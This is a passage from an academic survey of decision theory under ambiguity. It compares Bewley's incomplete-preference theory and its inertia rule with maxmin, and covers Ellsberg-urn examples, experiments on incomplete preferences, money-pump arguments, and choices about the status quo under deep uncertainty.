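Bewley's theory is right in three cases, while loss aversion and maxmin, which predicts no effect of ownership anywhere, are each right in two. But Bewley's theory fails when both bets are ambiguous, which is serious because the effect should be largest there. Suppose an agent owns a black ticket and can swap it for one on a second urn, filled separately. Each ticket may be worth anything from $20 to $40, so the swap could gain or lose up to $20, compared with at most $10 for a swap to red. Maltz and Romagnoli prove a similar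 result for Ortoleva's version with a symmetrical set of priors. If an agent shows a bias toward what it owns when only the alternative is ambiguous, it must also show that bias when both bets are. The theory could avoid this prediction only if people assumed that the two unknown bags had similar contents, and nothing in the experiment suggested that. Maltz and Romagnoli conjecture that people keep what they have because they find it hard to compare options of different kinds, rather than because of ambiguity itself.

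### Experiments on missing preferences

Preferences may be incomplete even if inertia wrongly describes how people act on them. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for incompleteness in 21 choices between an urn with unknown contents and one with known contents. A win from either urn paid €15, and the chance of winning from the known urn fell from 100 per cent to zero in steps of five percentage points. Subjects could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

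A maxmin agent should use the random device at most once. In Ellsberg's urn, it would be indifferent between the black ticket and a ticket that wins on 20 known balls, and would strictly prefer one of the two at any other number. Bewley's agent cannot rank the black ticket against a ticket that wins on any known number of balls between 20 and 40, and might use the random device throughout that range.

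Of the 35 subjects in the main analysis, 48 per cent chose the indifference option more than once, usually in consecutive rows. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 others who made plainly inferior choices, but report similar results with everyone included. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the repeated indifference, because 90 per cent of subjects used the option at most once in a separate experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50. When the prize on the unknown urn was raised to €20, subjects chose indifference at higher known odds, as a set of priors would imply.

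These results count against maxmin but not against every theory with complete preferences. Letting the device choose mixes the ambiguous bet with a known one, and under certainty-independence such a mixture is never better than both of its parts. If that axiom fails, a person with complete preferences can strictly prefer to randomise over a whole range of odds. The later experiment in Cettolin and Riedl (2019), *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this possibility by measuring what subjects would pay to randomise. Someone who likes randomising should be willing to pay for it, while someone who cannot rank the bets need not be. Among the people who had shown the repeated pattern, about half behaved consistently with incomplete preferences and a third with a liking for randomisation. The behaviour of the rest fitted both. If the shares carry over, incompleteness is the better explanation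 for roughly a quarter of all subjects.

Other evidence suggests caution in reading randomisation this way. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations, and attributes most mixing to stochastic choice and only a small part to incomplete preferences or a preference for mixtures.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided randomisation by letting people say they did not know how they ranked two bets. The bets paid different sums depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from their answers, ignoring any "don't know" answers, and used the estimate to choose a bet for them. Of 639 subjects, 39 per cent answered "don't know" at least once, but only about 3 per cent of all comparisons received that answer, even though Nielsen and Rigotti had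 picked bets they expected to be hard to rank.

The source of the incompleteness is a greater problem for Bewley. Among people unsure of the probability of a verb, 43 per cent reported incompleteness, but so did 36 per cent of those who were sure. The share was the same in a version with known odds. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mainly unsure of their tastes, in this case how much risk they wanted to take. That fits Aumann's theory of incomplete preferences better than Bewley's, in which the agent's tastes are complete. Cettolin and Riedl's main task left little room for uncertain tastes, because both urns paid the same prize and only the chance of winning differed.

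In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) also kept the prize fixed. At the University of Toronto, 218 students bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. In each of 12 rounds, they stated the known chance of winning that they valued as much as each bet, either as a single number or as a range. If the known chance drawn for payment fell inside the range, the student received either that chance or the bet at random. Students also chose between the two bets directly, and could mix them in any proportion.

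The two theories can lead to different answers for the Ellsberg tickets. The black and red-or-yellow tickets are bets on opposite events. A maxmin agent would give single numbers, 22 per cent for black (20 balls of 90) and 56 per cent for red-or-yellow (50 of 90), which add up to less than 100 per cent. Bewley's agent could give ranges, 22 to 44 per cent for black and 56 to 78 per cent for red-or-yellow.

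The students' answers fitted expected utility with a single prior in 53 per cent of rounds and showed the pattern distinctive of maxmin in only 0.5 per cent. Students gave at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds. In 90 per cent of the rounds with a range, their answers contradicted a broad class of complete preferences with multiple priors, which includes maxmin. In 43 per cent of the rounds with a range, their answers contradicted every complete preference that meets two weak conditions, convexity (if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them) and a limited form of transitivity.

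A single answer can rule out every theory in which preferences are complete and convex. Suppose a student gives the range 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. Instead of a known 55 per cent chance, she accepts an even mixture of that chance with the left-hand bet, or with the right-hand bet. By convexity, she should also accept an even mixture of these two mixtures. But one of the two bets must win, so this combination gives a 52.5 per cent chance, which is worse than the 55 per cent she could have had.

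About a sixth of all rounds were of this kind, and Halevy and colleagues argue that an adaptation of Bewley's model explains these rounds more simply than further changes to complete preferences would. They also report checks against confusion, random slips and unstable preferences. But the task had no status quo, and in 91 per cent of the rounds with a range, students also mixed the two bets when choosing between them. The results therefore support Bewley's unanimity rule for a minority of choices but do not test the inertia rule.

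## Series of choices and deep uncertainty

The best argument for the inertia rule is that an agent without it can lose money through a series of swaps. Suppose an agent owns a red ticket and a dollar. Together they are worth $31 under every prior, while a black ticket is worth $20 to $40 depending on the prior. The agent does not rank the two options, so it may swap for the black ticket. It does not rank the black ticket against a red ticket alone either, so it may swap again and end up with the red ticket but not the dollar. An agent that follows the inertia rule refuses the first swap, because the black ticket is not better under every prior. More generally, every swap this agent accepts raises its expected utility under every prior, so no series of swaps can leave it with a worse version of what it had.

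### Turning down a certain gain

Inertia can, however, make an agent miss a certain gain. Suppose someone offers the agent a black ticket for $25 and later a red-or-yellow ticket for $55. Bewley's agent refuses both, because black may be worth only $20 and red-or-yellow only $50. Yet the two tickets together cost $80 and pay $90 whatever colour is drawn, so the agent has turned down a certain $10. A maxmin agent that judges each offer separately also refuses both. An agent with a single prior would not refuse both, because refusing black means expecting at most 25 black balls and refusing red-or-yellow means expecting at least 35.

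One reply is that the rules should apply to whole plans. Buying both tickets gains $10 under every prior, so Bewley's agent prefers that plan to buying nothing. In *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, Bewley (1987) applied the theory to programs of choices over time. He called a program maximal if the agent prefers no other program to it. The agent need not plan for every contingency in detail to find a maximal program. In certain circumstances, a finite calculation in each period is enough, even if it ignores the distant future. An agent that chooses this way behaves much like a satisficer, someone who settles for an option that is good enough.

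The maxmin agent only needs to foresee the second offer to buy black. It knows it will complete the pair, because once it owns black, adding red-or-yellow for $55 raises its worst case from $20 to $35. After buying black, Bewley's agent would hold a ticket worth $20 to $40, depending on the prior, and could buy the second ticket to end up with a certain $35. It does not rank these two positions, so inertia leads it to keep black alone. To complete the pair, it has to treat the plan, rather than its current holding, as the status quo. It then buys the second ticket, because stopping with black alone is not better under every prior.

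Planning does not help if the second offer, red-or-yellow, comes as a surprise, because an agent who has already refused black cannot go back and buy it. The standard model of choice over time uses a tree of all the events that might occur. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends it to agents who discover new possibilities and know that there may be others they have not thought of. That case is more realistic over long horizons, and in it an agent with Bewley's preferences cannot avoid forgoing some gains.

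### Paying to avoid information

Elga and Gustafsson argue that ambiguity-averse agents with complete preferences will pay for something they could have kept for free, which is different from refusing a gain. In their example, the coin bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The ambiguous bet pays $100 if an unrelated event occurs, and the probability *p* of that event is anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The coin bet is worth $50. A maxmin agent values the ambiguous bet and a $100 bet against the same event at $30 each.

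Now suppose the agent learns whether the two events match, meaning that both happen or neither does. The probability of a match is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is. If they match, the probability of heads becomes ½*p* ÷ ½ = *p*. If they differ, it becomes 1 − *p*. Either way, the chance of heads now ranges from 30 to 70 per cent, so a maxmin agent that updates each prior by Bayes' rule values the coin bet at only $30.

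The money pump starts with an agent that holds the coin bet with a $1 fee attached. The agent can pay another $1 to avoid the news and keep the bet. If it refuses, it hears the news and can then swap the coin bet, fee included, for the ambiguous bet without a fee. After either piece of news, the maxmin agent values the coin bet at $29 and the ambiguous bet at $30, so it would swap. It foresees that refusing to pay would leave it with the ambiguous bet, which it values at $30 beforehand, while paying would leave it with a bet worth $48. It therefore pays, although it could have kept the coin bet for just the original $1 fee by refusing both offers. It would pay up to $19 to avoid the news.

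The general argument does not assume maxmin or any particular way of updating. It has five main premises:

- The agent prefers a bet on the known event to one on the ambiguous event, and a bet against the known event to one against the ambiguous event.
- Its preferences are complete and transitive, before and after the news, and its tastes do not change.
- Once it has learned something, only payoffs in the states that remain possible affect its preferences. Elga and Gustafsson call this Learning Elimination.
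- A small enough penalty makes an option worse without making it worse than an inferior alternative.
- The agent foresees its own choices and chooses rationally at every point that it can reach without an irrational choice.

If the events match, the coin bet and the ambiguous bet pay the same in every remaining state, so the agent is indifferent. If they differ, completeness leaves two possibilities. The agent may find the ambiguous bet at least as good as the coin bet. It then no longer prefers the coin bet after either piece of news, and the pump works as above. Otherwise, it still prefers the coin bet. But when the events differ, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against the ambiguous event, and a bet on tails pays the same as a bet on it. The agent therefore prefers the bet against the ambiguous event to the bet on tails, which reverses its original preference, and the pump works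 with those two bets.

The same trouble arises for an agent that ignores its future choices. It would swap the ambiguous bet plus $1, worth $31, for the coin bet minus $1, worth $49. After the news, it would swap that for the plain ambiguous bet, leaving it a dollar poorer than if it had kept its original bet.

### Why Bewley's agent accepts the news

The argument does not apply to Bewley's agent, because the agent does not rank the coin bet against the ambiguous bet. It also has no reason to pay in the same situation. If the events match, the ambiguous bet pays the same as the coin bet and has no fee, so the agent swaps and saves a dollar. If they differ, it cannot rank the two bets and keeps the one it has. Refusing to pay therefore leaves it with the coin bet's payoff and an even chance of a $1 fee, which is worth $49.50 under every prior, compared with $48 if it pays.

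This result is an instance of dynamic consistency, which requires preferences before and after news to fit together. For example, an agent that will prefer one option whatever it learns should prefer it now. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* recounts a proof by Paolo Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci that Bewley preferences are dynamically consistent when the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Maxmin preferences are not always dynamically consistent. In Ellsberg's urn, the maxmin agent prefers black-or-yellow, worth $60, to red-or-yellow, worth $50. Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay $90. If not, the lowest expected payoff is $36 for black-or-yellow and $38.57 for red-or-yellow, so the agent then prefers red-or-yellow.

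The paper's repair is to add priors until the maxmin choices become consistent. The new set combines any prior's probability of yellow with any prior's probabilities for red and black once yellow is ruled out. In the urn, the expected number of red balls then ranges from about 21 to 42, so the repair ignores the agent's knowledge that there are exactly 30. Black-or-yellow may now be worth only $48, so the agent prefers red-or-yellow from the start, and the Ellsberg pattern disappears. The larger set also leaves more pairs unranked under the unanimity rule, and Bewley's agent would no longer buy a red ticket for $25, for example.

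### The separate argument against incomplete preferences

Elga and Gustafsson leave theories such as Bewley's to an argument that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, directs at incompleteness itself. Suppose the agent holds a red ticket and receives four offers in turn: red minus $1, red minus $2, black, and black minus $1. Accepting any of them ends the series. The agent reasons backwards:

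1. At the fourth offer, it does not rank red against black minus $1, so it might end up with either.
2. Refusing the third offer, black, could therefore leave it with black minus $1, which is worse, and could not lead to anything it prefers to black. It would accept black as a precaution.
3. The second offer is then a choice between red minus $2 and black, which it does not rank, so it might end up with either.
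4. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with red minus $2, and could not lead to anything it prefers to red minus $1. It accepts the first offer and loses a dollar, although it could have kept red by refusing all four.

An agent that follows the inertia rule refuses every offer and keeps its red ticket. Gustafsson argues that it does not help agents to be certain that they will follow some rule for choosing between unranked options, because what it is rational to do now cannot depend on what one will in fact do later. The rule would help only if breaking it were irrational, and he sees nothing irrational in taking black minus $1 at the fourth offer, because the agent does not prefer red to it.

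Bewley's theory thus avoids the money pump if rationality requires inertia, but not, on Gustafsson's premises, if inertia is only a habit. The most doubtful of these premises is the need for precaution, which requires the agent to give up a dollar to guard against a choice that it knows it will not make. *There are no coherence theorems* also stresses that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, and holds that one assumption crucial to the case for completeness is probably false.

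### Plans, memory and the meaning of exploitation

Resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even if one would not otherwise choose what it prescribes, could also block the money pumps. A resolute maxmin agent would plan to hear the news and keep the coin bet. But after the news it prefers the ambiguous bet, and Gustafsson objects that acting against one's preference is irrational. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original ones were flawed.

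Bewley's agent can be resolute without acting against any preference. What Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach requires an agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. On this basis, the agent that planned to buy both tickets can complete the purchase. Gustafsson again objects that departing from the plan would not be irrational either.

An agent could also remember its past options and bets. After swapping red plus $1 for black, it could refuse plain red because it once had something better. Gustafsson calls the lost dollar a sunk cost, which should not affect a choice between what is still available. Mark Machina defended taking the past into account with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself, and after the toss she prefers giving the treat to the winner. Gustafsson answers that she cares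 about fairness, which belongs in the description of the outcome. Memory could also protect the maxmin agent from paying to avoid news. If the agent rejected Learning Elimination and still counted what the coin bet would have paid in the states that the news ruled out, it could go on treating the bet as safe.

Even a successful money pump may not prove irrationality. Gustafsson holds that it does, however unlikely the agent is to meet an exploiter, because rationality should not depend on luck. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the core requirements of standard decision theory can be justified as means to an agent's ends only if the agent wants its choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that their conclusion depends on answering the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. Forgone gains are even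 harder to count as exploitation, because an agent that refuses both tickets loses nothing it had.

### Two decisions under deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, the evidence is consistent with a wide set of priors, and maxmin and Bewley's rule can lead to very different choices. Suppose a measure costing 2 prevents a harm of 100 whose probability is between 1 and 20 per cent. Without the measure, the expected loss is between 1 and 20. A maxmin agent compares the certain loss of 2 with the worst-case expected loss of 20 and adopts the measure. Bewley's agent finds the measure better if the probability is above 2 per cent and worse if it is below, so it keeps whatever is in place.

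Suppose an old treatment works in 50 per cent of cases and a new one in somewhere between 40 and 90 per cent. A maxmin agent chooses the old treatment because its 50 per cent success rate is higher than the new one's worst case of 40 per cent. Bewley's agent keeps whichever treatment is already in use.

| Already in place | Maxmin | Bewley |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | Adopts the measure | Does nothing |
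| The measure | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Old treatment | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| New treatment | Returns to the old one | Keeps it |

Maxmin therefore does not always favour intervention. It favours the measure but not the new treatment because it considers only the worst case. Bewley's rule considers all the priors, but any one of them can rule out a change, however little is at stake under that prior. In the first case, the expected net effect of adopting the measure ranges from a loss of 1 to a gain of 18, depending on the prior.

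The rules differ more as the set of priors widens. Bewley's agent introduces the measure only if the lowest plausible probability of harm is above 2 per cent. If that probability is zero, the agent will not introduce any measure with a positive cost. A maxmin agent uses the highest plausible probability instead, and will pay almost 100 to remove the risk if that probability is one.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate how extreme maxmin can be with an option that brings a gain (for example, $1) in every state except one, where it brings a tiny loss (for example, one cent). If a maxmin agent has no information at all, its set of priors includes one that gives the bad state probability 1, so it prefers getting nothing to taking the option. Bewley's agent would also decline the option if it started with nothing, but would keep the option if it already had it.

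Defenders of maxmin reply that its set of priors describes how a person chooses and need not contain every distribution the evidence allows. A model by Thibault Gajdos and colleagues lets the person use a smaller set. This makes the rule less extreme, but the evidence no longer determines the choice, because someone has to decide which priors to leave out.

### Who decides what the status quo is

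Bewley's rule requires a decision about what counts as the status quo, which the evidence does not settle. If a legislature has passed a measure that takes effect only next year, the status quo could be the new law or current practice, and the rule gives opposite advice in the two cases. Sometimes no option preserves the present state of affairs. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives the example of epidemiologists in early 2020 advising on lockdown or herd immunity, neither of which would have kept life as it was.

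Institutions often decide unranked cases by assigning a burden of proof, as criminal courts do. A regulator that requires proof of safety and one that requires proof of harm could hold the same set of priors and still decide every such case differently. Whoever chooses the default therefore has more influence as the evidence gets weaker. The grouping of decisions can also change the outcome. Two measures that protect against each other's failures may pass together when neither would pass alone, as with the black and red-or-yellow tickets.

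### When data can help

Better evidence can reduce the influence of the default. In *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* (1988), Bewley argues that a classical confidence region can be seen as the set of average estimates that result from updating a standard set of priors on the data. A hypothesis test then shows whether acting as if the hypothesis were true is rational in the Knightian sense. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (2011), he defines a standardised degree of uncertainty aversion for linear regression models with normally distributed errors. Each degree corresponds to a set of priors centred on a uniform one, and the resulting set of estimates has the same properties as a standard confidence region.

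Suppose the new treatment works for 13 of 20 patients in a trial. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 44 to 86 per cent. This includes the old treatment's 50 per cent success rate, so an agent using that interval keeps the old treatment. If the new treatment works for 65 of 100 patients, the interval narrows to about 56 to 74 per cent, and both rules choose the new treatment. A higher confidence level widens the interval and makes change less likely. Bewley asks what degree of uncertainty aversion the popular 5 per cent significance level implies.

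More data do not always narrow the set. If someone draws balls from Ellsberg's urn and reports only whether each one is red, no number of draws will reveal how many of the others are black. Econometricians call this partial identification. Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that partial identification has large consequences for credible predictions of important social outcomes. In such cases, Bewley's agent may have to rely on the status quo however much data it collects.
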